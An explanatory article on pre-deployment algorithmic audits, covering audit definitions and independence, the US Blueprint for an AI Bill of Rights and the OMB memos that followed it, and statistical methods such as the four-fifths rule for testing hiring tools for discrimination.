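# Pre-Deployment Algorithmic Audits: Methods, Independence, and Whether They Are Voluntary or Binding

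## What is a pre-deployment algorithmic audit?

A pre-deployment algorithmic audit is an examination of an automated system before anyone uses it on people. The auditor checks the system, or the organisation that built it, against stated criteria and reports the findings, such as that the system works as claimed or that it rejects one group of applicants far more often than another. Such audits cover software that ranks job applicants, checks welfare claims or reads medical scans. They also cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The organisation that builds a system is its developer, and the organisation that uses it on people is its deployer. These are often different companies, so any law requiring an audit has to specify which of them is responsible for it.

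The word "audit" has no agreed meaning in this field. The German Marshall Fund's 2022 policy paper *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* observed that laws and policies use it both for a company's self-assessment and for a rigorous review by independent outsiders. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), which catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations working on or near algorithmic audits, points out that this confusion makes it hard for outsiders to verify a company's claim that its product has passed an audit.

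### The parts of an audit

Older industries have a firmer definition. ISO 9000:2015, the international vocabulary of quality management, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* page reproduces the wording. An audit on this model has an object, criteria, evidence and an auditor, but it is of little use to anyone else unless it also leads to a report and some consequence. To illustrate each part, suppose a software company has built a program that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain is thinking of buying it.

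An audit could examine the scoring model alone, the model together with the cut-off below which applications are screened out, the data behind the model, or the software company's own procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to examine one component and draw a conclusion about the whole. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as having an object that one can name, so a paper about the fairness of hiring algorithms in general is research rather than an audit.

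An auditor needs criteria to turn a measurement into a finding. Suppose the program passes 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, which here is 42/60, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, so an auditor who applies the rule reports a problem. An auditor whose only criterion is that hiring should be "fair" could use the same ratio to justify reporting a problem or not reporting one.

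An audit may draw only on the program's answers to test applications, or also on training records, internal emails and interviews with staff. ISO's minimum standard is that auditors have no responsibility for what they examine. Birhane and colleagues apply a similar standard to AI, under which a company's own employees can audit its product if they are adequately separate from the engineers who made it.

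Brundage and colleagues want the audit report to give the scope, the level of confidence, the reasoning, and the conditions under which the conclusion holds, with a redacted public version if the full report would reveal secrets. Actual audits can fall well short of this. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and according to the German Marshall Fund, readers could see the result only after signing a nondisclosure agreement.

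The part most often missing from an audit is a consequence. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an effective external audit must end in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that other people can act on it. Facebook's civil rights audit had no such outcome. The company commissioned it in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, and the auditors' 89-page report of July 2020 was severely critical. Facebook said it would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and no mechanism existed to make it do more. The problem extends beyond Facebook. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and found that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors sought.

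### Evaluation, impact assessment, certification and conformity assessment

Several related terms overlap with "audit", including "evaluation", which means a test of what a system does. Measuring how often the hiring program misjudges qualified applicants is an evaluation. The result can be used as evidence in an audit, but on its own it includes neither a criterion for judging the program nor a verdict.

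An impact assessment is a written forecast, usually by the developer or deployer, of whom a system may harm and how. Canada's version for federal agencies is a questionnaire. As the German Marshall Fund described it in 2022, agencies complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, to confirm that the answers match what the engineers built. That second round is close to an audit. The two overlap in practice, because an examination early enough to change the design serves much the same purpose as an impact assessment, even if it is called an audit.

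Certification is a formal statement that an object meets a standard, usually based on an audit by the certifying body. A conformity assessment is the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on the market. For some products the manufacturer does the assessment itself, and for others it must use a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by an EU state. In 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, the German Marshall Fund classed the Act's conformity assessments for high-risk AI as internal audits, with possible outside audits for remote biometric identification.

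### First, second and third parties

In a first-party audit, the developer audits its own system, as the software company's compliance staff would in the example. A customer or a hired contractor conducts a second-party audit. Here, that could be the supermarket chain's testers or a consultancy working for the software company. A body independent of the developer, such as a university group with no stake in the sale, conducts a third-party audit.

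Authors disagree mostly about how to classify a consultancy that the developer hires. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) treats the developer's contractors, including the big accountancy firms, as second parties and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contract. The AI Now Institute makes the same distinction. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses "second party" for the customer's side of a contract and "third party" for any ostensibly independent firm engaged specifically for the audit. It notes that scrutiny by journalists, academics and non-profits is not conventionally called an audit. Instead of numbering the parties, Birhane and colleagues call every auditor with a contract "internal". A company that announces a "third-party audit" may therefore have chosen and paid the auditor itself.

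Whether an auditor works for the developer also affects when they can do an audit. Outsiders can now examine a frontier model before release if the developer gives them access. Brundage and colleagues report that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed, though these were evaluations more than full audits. This is a change since 2022, when the German Marshall Fund wrote that external audits necessarily come after deployment, whereas a developer's own auditors have full access before it.

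### From design to use

An auditor can find different faults at different stages of the hiring program's development. At the design stage, the developer decides what the program should predict, perhaps whether a new employee will stay for a year, and the auditor can ask whether that is a sensible stand-in for being good at the job. Once the training data exist, the auditor can count who is in them.

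An auditor with access to a working model can submit the same application under two different names, then repeat the test with ten thousand other applications. *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020) argues that an algorithm demands far more specificity than human decision-making usually does, which lets investigators probe its decisions in ways they cannot probe a person's. Reading the source code helps less than one might expect. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) points out that no line of code is likely to contain an instruction to discriminate, and that some harmful behaviour arises only when the algorithm runs on a particular dataset.

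The supermarket chain then makes its own choices, such as where to set the cut-off. The same scores might give an impact ratio of 0.9 at a lenient cut-off and 0.6 at a strict one. The chain can still calculate the ratio in advance by running the program on old applications.

Other problems appear only in use. Recruiters may overrule the program for some applicants more than for others. The people who apply may differ from the people in the test data, and in time they learn what the program rewards. Sandvig and colleagues describe how, in 2012, some YouTube uploaders learned to gain viewers and advertising money by marking their videos as "responses" to popular clips, often about news or politics, and giving them suggestive thumbnails. The designers had meant the response feature to encourage conversation. A test before launch would have caught the problem only if the testers had thought of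 the trick.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about a frontier system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They propose that each finding have a validity period and lapse early if its assumptions stop holding, with new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. The meaning of "before deployment" is also uncertain for frontier models, because a developer may use a model internally before any customer sees it. Brundage and colleagues count internal use as deployment, so by their definition an audit just before public release may come after deployment has begun.

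### Where algorithm audits came from

The practice began with outsiders testing things already in use. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers pairs of equivalent résumés, one with a name such as Emily and the other with a name such as Lakisha, and compared the replies. These studies are field experiments and have little in common with financial audits except the name.

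In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed doing the same to internet platforms. They opened with a case from aviation. American Airlines ran a reservation system, SABRE, that listed many airlines' flights but favoured its own, and the company's president told Congress that this preference was the reason for having built it. US regulators responded in 1984 with a rule that anyone could ask for the system's ranking criteria. Since modern platforms guard their algorithms as trade secrets, Sandvig and colleagues set out five ways to investigate them:

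- reading the code;
- surveying users, or collecting the results they see;
- querying the platform automatically;
- creating fake accounts;
- recruiting real people as testers.

They preferred the last, partly because automated queries and fake accounts risked breaching US computer-crime law. They also foresaw a conflict that the housing studies had avoided. Those studies estimated discrimination across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually, whereas an algorithm auditor usually accuses one company, which is likely to fight back.

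The best-known early audit is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested three products already on sale, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru ran the products on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, which they had labelled by gender and skin type. Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, but the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% for Microsoft's product, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM's. For lighter-skinned men, it was at most 0.8%. The African photographs were on average of lower quality, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, where quality was consistent, and found the same pattern. None of the vendors' documentation had reported accuracy on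 existing benchmarks.

Any of the three companies could have run this test before selling its product, but outsiders had no public service to query until release. An outsider can audit a product before release only if the developer consents or is under pressure that makes it hard to refuse.

### From voluntary to binding

That pressure varies in strength. An audit is binding when the law requires it and sets a legal consequence for not complying. A safe harbour, in the middle of the table, legally protects those who meet a stated condition, such as passing an audit.

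| Step | What happens | What refusal or failure costs |
|---|---|---|
| Published principle | A government or other body recommends audits | Nothing in law |
| Company pledge | A developer promises to have its systems checked | Reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit if the promise was deceptive |
| Condition of purchase, or safe harbour | A buyer accepts only audited systems, or a statute protects companies that pass | The sale, or the protection |
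| Required self-assessment | The law makes a company examine its own system | A penalty for skipping it, though the company judges the substance |
| Required independent audit | The law makes a company bring in an outsider | A penalty for having no audit; a bad result may or may not stop the system |
| Government approval before release | The system stays off the market until an agency agrees | No release |

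The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is on the first step because it called for systems to be open to independent evaluation but was not binding. New York City's 2021 law on automated hiring tools is on the fifth. Aircraft certification is an example of the last, since an airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design.

A higher step does not guarantee a more thorough audit. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo yearly external audits. But according to the German Marshall Fund's 2022 reading of the text, the auditors only check that a platform has assessed its own risks and that its remedies match its findings.

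An audit's legal status also doesn't determine how much it changes. *Gender Shades* had no legal force, yet *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021) describes a follow-up study that measured whether companies had narrowed the gaps. *Saving Face* (2020) then compared products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Clarifai's was the only one that no earlier public audit had tested for gender classification, and it showed notably larger disparities on that task. This is consistent with the idea that public exposure pushes companies to fix their products, although Clarifai could differ from its rivals for many other reasons. An audit required as a condition of purchase can have even more force if the buyer is a government and the contract is large.

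Legal audit requirements can also be ineffective. An employer that ignores an audit law faces no penalty if no agency checks for missing audits, and a company can comply only on paper. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases by requiring the company to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme. Assessors measure the company against its own goals, so these assessments are weaker than audits against an external standard. The German Marshall Fund cites the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle, who found that doing well in the assessments had little to do with a company's actual privacy practices. Google submitted an assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against several of its services.

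## What did the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights ask for, and what became of it?

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a white paper on how organisations should design, test and use automated systems that affect the American public. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and does not regulate companies, published it on 4 October 2022 after a year of public consultation. Axios' *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) described US regulation of AI at the time as "minimal or nonexistent".

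OSTP's Blueprint set out five principles. Two of them, "safe and effective systems" and "algorithmic discrimination protections", cover most of what a pre-deployment audit would examine. The other three concern data privacy, telling people about a system and explaining its decisions, and access to a human who can correct mistakes. A technical companion in the same document turns each principle into a list of expectations. The expectations apply to any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, whether or not it uses machine learning, so a simple scoring formula for welfare claims would count.

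### Safe and effective systems

The companion first recommends that, before introducing a system, its developer or deployer ask outside experts and the people it will affect about the risks, record their concerns and reconsider the design. OSTP accepted that companies might have to consult confidentially before a product launch.

The White House companion recommends testing a system in conditions as close as possible to real use and taking account of the people who operate it or review its output. A new deployment in different conditions may need new tests. The testers should then compare the system with the existing procedure, with human performance as the minimum it has to reach. In the hiring example, the supermarket chain would compare the scoring program with its own recruiters. One of OSTP's examples of inadequate proof is a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals adopted.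 An independent study found that it performed worse than its designer had claimed and tired staff with false alerts.

The Blueprint said that monitoring should continue as long as the system is in use. It also said that the deployer should check whether predictions come true, without relying on operators' opinions of them, and should be able to go back to an earlier system that worked.

The companion also says that testers should be able to conclude that a system should not be deployed, but it sets no threshold for passing. OSTP's firmest instruction is that nobody should build a system to violate people's safety, and that a system that does so unintentionally should stay out of use until someone has dealt with the risk. The developer and deployer of an inaccurate hiring program still decide whether to deploy it.

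The expectations for independent evaluation were more ambitious. OSTP wanted researchers, journalists, ethics review boards, inspectors general and third-party auditors to have access to the system, for example through an interface that their own software could query, and to samples of the associated data. The access should be:

- timely, and to the version that is ready for deployment;
- genuine and unfiltered, covering the full system;
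- secure against withdrawal, unless the company has a reasonable and verified justification.

With this kind of access, Buolamwini and Gebru could have tested the face-classification products before they went on sale. But OSTP made access subject to privacy, security and intellectual property law, which gives a reluctant company several grounds to refuse.

### Protection against algorithmic discrimination

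OSTP defined algorithmic discrimination as unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavour people because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic. The definition covers unequal results that nobody intended. The White House's *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections*, the companion's chapter on the subject, lists its expectations roughly in the order a developer would meet them.

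The Blueprint calls for an equity assessment first, while the developer is designing the system or the deployer is buying it. The assessors review the proposed data and its history, accessibility for disabled people and the system's purpose to identify which groups the system could disadvantage. OSTP wanted them to consider rural residents and people in persistent poverty as well as the groups that discrimination law protects.

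The Blueprint also expects developers to guard against proxies, which are attributes that correlate closely with a demographic feature. Removing race from the hiring program achieves little if the applicant's postcode reveals it. Developers should therefore test each attribute for correlation with demographic data and remove any proxy they find, perhaps substituting another attribute. At a minimum, they should avoid giving a proxy undue weight and monitor the results.

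A poor choice of what to predict can cause similar harm. The companion describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' future needs from the cost of their past care. Black patients generally had less access to care, so less had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. Researchers reduced the bias by predicting other things, such as active chronic conditions.

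The Blueprint calls for disparity testing both before launch and in use. OSTP wanted a broad set of measures, including accuracy for each group, equality of outcomes, and calibration (whether a given score implies the same likelihood for every group). It set no numerical limit such as the four-fifths rule. A deployer whose program had an impact ratio of 0.70 would have to document the disparity and justify any continued use. Developers should also compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact.

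Finally, the organisation should report all this in an algorithmic impact assessment, including any disparities that remain. The assessment should also specify who performs it, who evaluates the system and how the organisation takes any corrective action. The organisation should publish the assessment "whenever possible".

### What "non-binding" meant

According to its opening legal disclaimer, the Blueprint "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". The disclaimer adds that the principles may be inappropriate for some government uses and makes particular allowance for law enforcement and national security.

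Suppose an employer skips every test in the Blueprint's technical companion, and its hiring program then rejects a qualified woman because of her sex. The Blueprint gives her no claim over the missing tests. If the employer is a federal agency, the disclaimer expressly denies that the Blueprint creates "any legal right, benefit, or defense" against the government. She can still sue under existing discrimination law, but she would have to show discrimination, and the employer never had to write the impact assessment that might have helped her.

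### From white paper to orders for agencies

A year later, in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden made similar practices compulsory for the federal government's own AI. The order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies for running federal agencies, to set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. It cited the Blueprint and a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology as sources.

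On 28 March 2024 OMB issued the resulting memo, known as M-24-10 and titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the practices or stop using the AI, though they could seek extensions and waivers. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compare the memo with the Blueprint and find that some of the wording on testing is identical. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memo, so she is not a neutral observer, but readers can check the overlap in the texts themselves.

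President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. On 23 January he told OMB to revise M-24-10 within 60 days, and on 3 April 2025 OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB still had to issue guidance after the revocation, because two statutes, from 2020 and 2022, also required it.

M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, employment, health or safety. Much of the testing regime survived:

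| | Blueprint (October 2022) | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nobody | Federal agencies | Federal agencies |
| Testing before use | Recommended, in realistic conditions | Compulsory, in realistic conditions | Compulsory, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Recommended, and public where possible | Compulsory | Compulsory |
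| Discrimination | Test for disparities and reduce harmful ones | Reduce unlawful discrimination and harmful bias | Look for possible violations of civil rights law; "appropriate mitigations" |
| Notice to people harmed, and opt-outs | Recommended | Compulsory, with exceptions | No general duty |
| If the system falls short | Consider not using it | Stop using it | Stop using it |

Under both memos, an agency that buys AI without access to the code or data still has to test it. It can query the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results.

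The largest cut was to the protections against discrimination. Friedler and Selbst note that the words "equity" and "bias" disappeared. They concede that some deletions may have been made only to streamline the memo, which OMB cut from about 14,700 words to 9,700, but they think the weakening was more likely deliberate. A separate order in 2025 rejected the legal theory of disparate impact, under which unequal results can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate. An agency that follows that order has less reason to act on a low impact ratio.

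M-25-21, the compulsory version, is also much less open to outsiders than the Blueprint. It gives journalists and academics no right of access. Someone inside the agency who had no part in developing the system must review each impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments but need not follow them. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

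### How agencies met the 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact AI met the minimum practices. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 of them had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and match their faces against a database. The five departments may still have done the testing, but outsiders can't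 tell.

Some agencies reclassified their systems, including the Department of Energy, which exempted two Microsoft Copilot tools from the requirements by moving them out of the high-impact category. That may well be right for an office assistant, but other downgrades are more questionable. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those in the earlier risk categories had become high-impact, while agencies had downgraded 32. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

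The same reasoning could remove most hiring software from the category, since a recruiter usually makes the final choice. In August 2026 the government's personnel agency advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general said the agency needed better classifications for such uses (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026).

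Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories and found that more than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some required risk information. Agencies posted many of these inventories before the April deadline, so the figure is better evidence of the work remaining than of final compliance.

A complete form is also weak evidence. In the 2024 inventories under M-24-10, Veterans Affairs wrote at length about the risks of its suicide prediction model and disclosed that the model's performance was degrading. The Department of Justice entered "None" for the key risks of every deployed system it had to assess, including a gunshot detector with well-known accuracy problems. Friedler and Selbst conclude that the memos' effectiveness depends partly on each administration's willingness to enforce its own rules.

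### The states

The Blueprint's influence on state law is harder to establish than its influence on the memos, because some state and local laws came first. OSTP pointed to a 2019 Idaho statute on pretrial risk assessments, the tools courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Idaho requires proof that such a tool is free of bias before anyone uses it, and opens the records behind it to public inspection. New York City's law on hiring tools also predates the Blueprint.

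Maryland has since required a governance document for the state's own use of AI. Friedler and Selbst cite this as a parallel to the OMB memos but do not trace it to the Blueprint. Even close similarities between the Blueprint and other state bills would be weak evidence of its influence, because OSTP drew on ideas that were already widespread. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI principles found that more than half included transparency, fairness and privacy.

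### Was a non-binding text worth having?

OSTP could publish the Blueprint within a year because it needed neither a vote in Congress nor a formal rule that companies could challenge in court. The health secretary, Xavier Becerra, said that his department was considering a rule to give the Blueprint legal force, "if the courts don't get in our way", according to Federal News Network's *White House AI ‘Bill of Rights’ sets higher bar for agencies*. A non-binding text could also cover hospitals, lenders, employers and police forces at once, with the details left for later. In its announcement, the White House invited policymakers to write the measures into law. Biden's order and OMB's memo did much of that for federal agencies within 18 months, which is the best evidence that the Blueprint worked as a template.

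The main objection to the Blueprint is that it gave companies that had chosen not to test their products no legal reason to start. OSTP itself wrote that good testing and consultation practices already existed but that organisations used them "too rarely and unevenly". The title also disappointed some readers. *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a notice from a human resources policy group, called a "blueprint" a step back from the bill of rights that the White House had first proposed.

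That the Blueprint did not last is a weaker objection, because the binding executive order that followed lasted only 15 months. The duties on federal agencies have lasted longer, partly because statutes support them. Those duties still do not apply to a private hospital or employer that uses AI for its own purposes. They apply to a private developer only when it sells to the government, because OMB requires contracts for high-impact AI to ensure compliance with the minimum practices.

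## How is a system tested for discrimination before it is used?

The Blueprint told developers to test for disparities before launch but set no limit on how large a disparity could be. US testers of hiring tools usually take a limit from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, adopted the Guidelines in 1978 with three other agencies. The Guidelines interpret Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how that law may apply to AI tools.

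The tester chooses a decision to test and the groups to compare, then obtains data. The tester calculates how often each group succeeds and checks whether chance could explain the gap. If chance is unlikely to explain it, the tester looks for the cause, tries alternatives and tests again.

### The decision, the groups and the data

The tester should examine the supermarket chain program's score and cut-off together. Under the Guidelines, an employer starts with the whole hiring process instead, and federal agencies don't usually expect it to examine each component if the overall process has no adverse impact (EEOC regulations, 2024 edition). If the chain's interviewers happened to offset a skewed scoring program, the chain would have little reason under the Guidelines to examine the program. But before deployment there are no final hires to count, so the tester has to judge the program by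 itself.

The Guidelines call for records by sex and for five racial and ethnic groups. They don't cover age or disability, which a tester has to add separately.

The chain's own past applications are probably the best data, because they come from the kinds of people and jobs the program will deal with. A developer with no customers yet may have to use another employer's applications or invent some. All these sources leave out people who never applied. If the chain's advertisements discourage women from applying, the selection rates among applicants will not show it.

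### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio compares a group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group, and the four-fifths rule sets the minimum at 0.8. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* gives an example in which an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

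The EEOC uses the rule to draw enforcers' attention to serious gaps, and says it is not a legal definition of discrimination. New York City later based its audit law on the same ratio.

The ratio takes no account of how many people the tester counted, so testers also calculate statistical significance. A common method divides the gap between two selection rates by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

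z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a gap is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the groups had equal chances, a gap that large would occur in about 5% of tests.

Suppose the chain runs the program on 300 old applications, and it selects 60 of 200 men (0.30) and 21 of 100 women (0.21). The combined selection rate is 81/300, or 0.27, which gives a standard error of 0.0544 for the difference between the two rates. Dividing the difference of 0.09 by the standard error gives a z of about 1.66. A larger employer runs a different version on 3,000 applications.

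| | Supermarket chain | Larger employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 60 of 200 (30%) | 600 of 2,000 (30%) |
| Women selected | 21 of 100 (21%) | 255 of 1,000 (25.5%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| z | 1.66 | 2.57 |
| How often chance would produce a gap this large | About 1 test in 10 | About 1 test in 100 |
| Statistically significant? | No | Yes |

The chain's program fails the four-fifths rule, but the evidence of a real difference is weak. The larger employer's program passes, although the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If that program had selected women at the same rate as men, it would have selected another 45 of the 1,000 women.

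Under the Guidelines, a gap too small to fail the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. In another of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. Hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would reverse the gap, so the agencies would not assume adverse impact without other evidence. The chain's result is less fragile, because three places would have to move from men to women before the program passed the rule, but the chain should still test more applications before deciding whether the program is fair.

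The EEOC argues against relying on statistical significance alone because a significance test often misses a large, real difference in a small sample. In a large sample, even a tiny difference can be significant, and software developers can create very large samples by scoring as many old applications as they can find. With 200,000 applications, in the same two-to-one mix of men and women, a gap of half a percentage point would be significant, and the tester would have to judge whether it matters in practice.

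The ratio can also be close to 1 when few people fail, even if one group fails much more often than another. In a hypothetical example from the EEOC, a ban on applicants with an arrest record excludes 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies would treat this difference as adverse impact. Testers should report the counts and rejection rates along with the ratio, and should choose their criteria before seeing the results.

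### Missing data and overlapping groups

Many employers don't know their applicants' race. The Guidelines give them a reason to find out, because agencies may infer adverse impact if an employer has kept no records and employs unusually few people from a group. That incentive may soon disappear, because the EEOC planned in July 2026 to propose ending the duty to keep these records, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). In the same month, the EEOC (2026) proposed removing requirements that employers report workforce data, with comments due by 24 August.

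A tester without records can ask applicants to volunteer the information, though those who answer may differ from those who don't. The tester can also guess race from names and addresses, but wrong guesses tend to hide disparities. Suppose a program selects 30% of one group and 21% of another equally large group, and the tester mistakenly assigns 20% of each group to the other. The measured rates become 28.2% and 22.8%, so the program passes with a measured ratio of 0.81 when the true ratio is 0.70.

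Checking race and sex separately can hide a disparity too. If a program selects 40 of every 100 white men, white women and Black men, but only 26 of every 100 Black women, and the four groups are equal in size, the ratio is 0.825 for women compared with men and for Black applicants compared with white applicants. Both ratios pass, but the ratio for Black women compared with any of the other three groups is 0.65.

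The EEOC's guidance does not require employers to compare such subgroups, because it considers a procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex unlikely to have one on a subgroup. That is a weak reason to skip a calculation that software can do in seconds, especially since Buolamwini and Gebru found high error rates for darker-skinned women. The harder problem is that smaller groups give less reliable results, and more comparisons produce more false alarms. A tester who makes 20 comparisons at the 5% level should expect about one statistically significant gap even if the program treats everyone equally.

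### Comparing errors as well as selections

Equal selection rates don't show that the program selected the right people. A tester who knows which applicants were qualified can compare error rates across groups, meaning how often the program rejects qualified people and how often it passes unqualified ones. The tester can also check calibration, which requires that people with the same score, say 70, be equally likely to be qualified whatever their group. If the program only passes or rejects people, the tester can instead compare the share of those passed who are qualified.

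These measures conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. The program passes 40 of group A's qualified applicants and 10 of its unqualified ones. The table compares two ways of treating group B.

| | Group A | Group B, with equal error rates | Group B, with a pass meaning the same |
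|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants passed | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants passed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Share of those passed who are qualified | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 20% |
| Group B's impact ratio | | 0.64 | 0.40 |

If the program makes errors at the same rate in both groups, a pass is much weaker evidence that someone is qualified in group B than in the other group. For a pass to mean the same thing in both groups, the program must be stricter with unqualified people from group B. Neither version satisfies the four-fifths rule. Equal selection rates would require passing 50 people from group B, at least 30 of them unqualified.

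The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. If b is the base rate, t the share of qualified people passed and f the share of unqualified people passed, then the share of those passed who are qualified is:

bt / [bt + (1 − b)f]

Suppose a program passes the same share of qualified people in both groups, and the same share of unqualified people. If the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people, then the share of passed people who are qualified will also differ, unless the program never passes an unqualified person or never passes a qualified one. Better predictions can narrow several gaps at once, but some gap will remain as long as the program makes mistakes and base rates differ. The tester has to decide which mistakes matter most. A qualified person whom the program wrongly rejects may care most about error rates, whereas a recruiter reading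 a score needs it to mean the same thing for everyone.

All of this assumes that the tester knows who is qualified. That information often comes from managers' past ratings or hiring decisions, which may be biased. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes work by Sariola and colleagues on data from a large study of age discrimination in hiring. Classifiers that looked unbiased on the usual measures showed a 10% disparity after the researchers corrected biased labels in the test data, and in some conditions the measured discrimination changed direction.

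### Looking for the cause

One possible cause is that the program responds directly to a person's group. Testers can check for this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the name. They don't need demographic records because they invent the applicants.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used matched pairs of candidates to test 14 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each candidate a phone interview.

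OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo selected white-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-named candidates. The gap comes from the pairs in which it selected only one candidate, who was white-named in 953 pairs and Black-named in 443. A split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet a gap of 2.12 points would fail the four-fifths rule only if the model selected fewer than 10.6% of white-named candidates.

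Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. Two of the nine results lost significance after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models with results on gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap on either race or gender.

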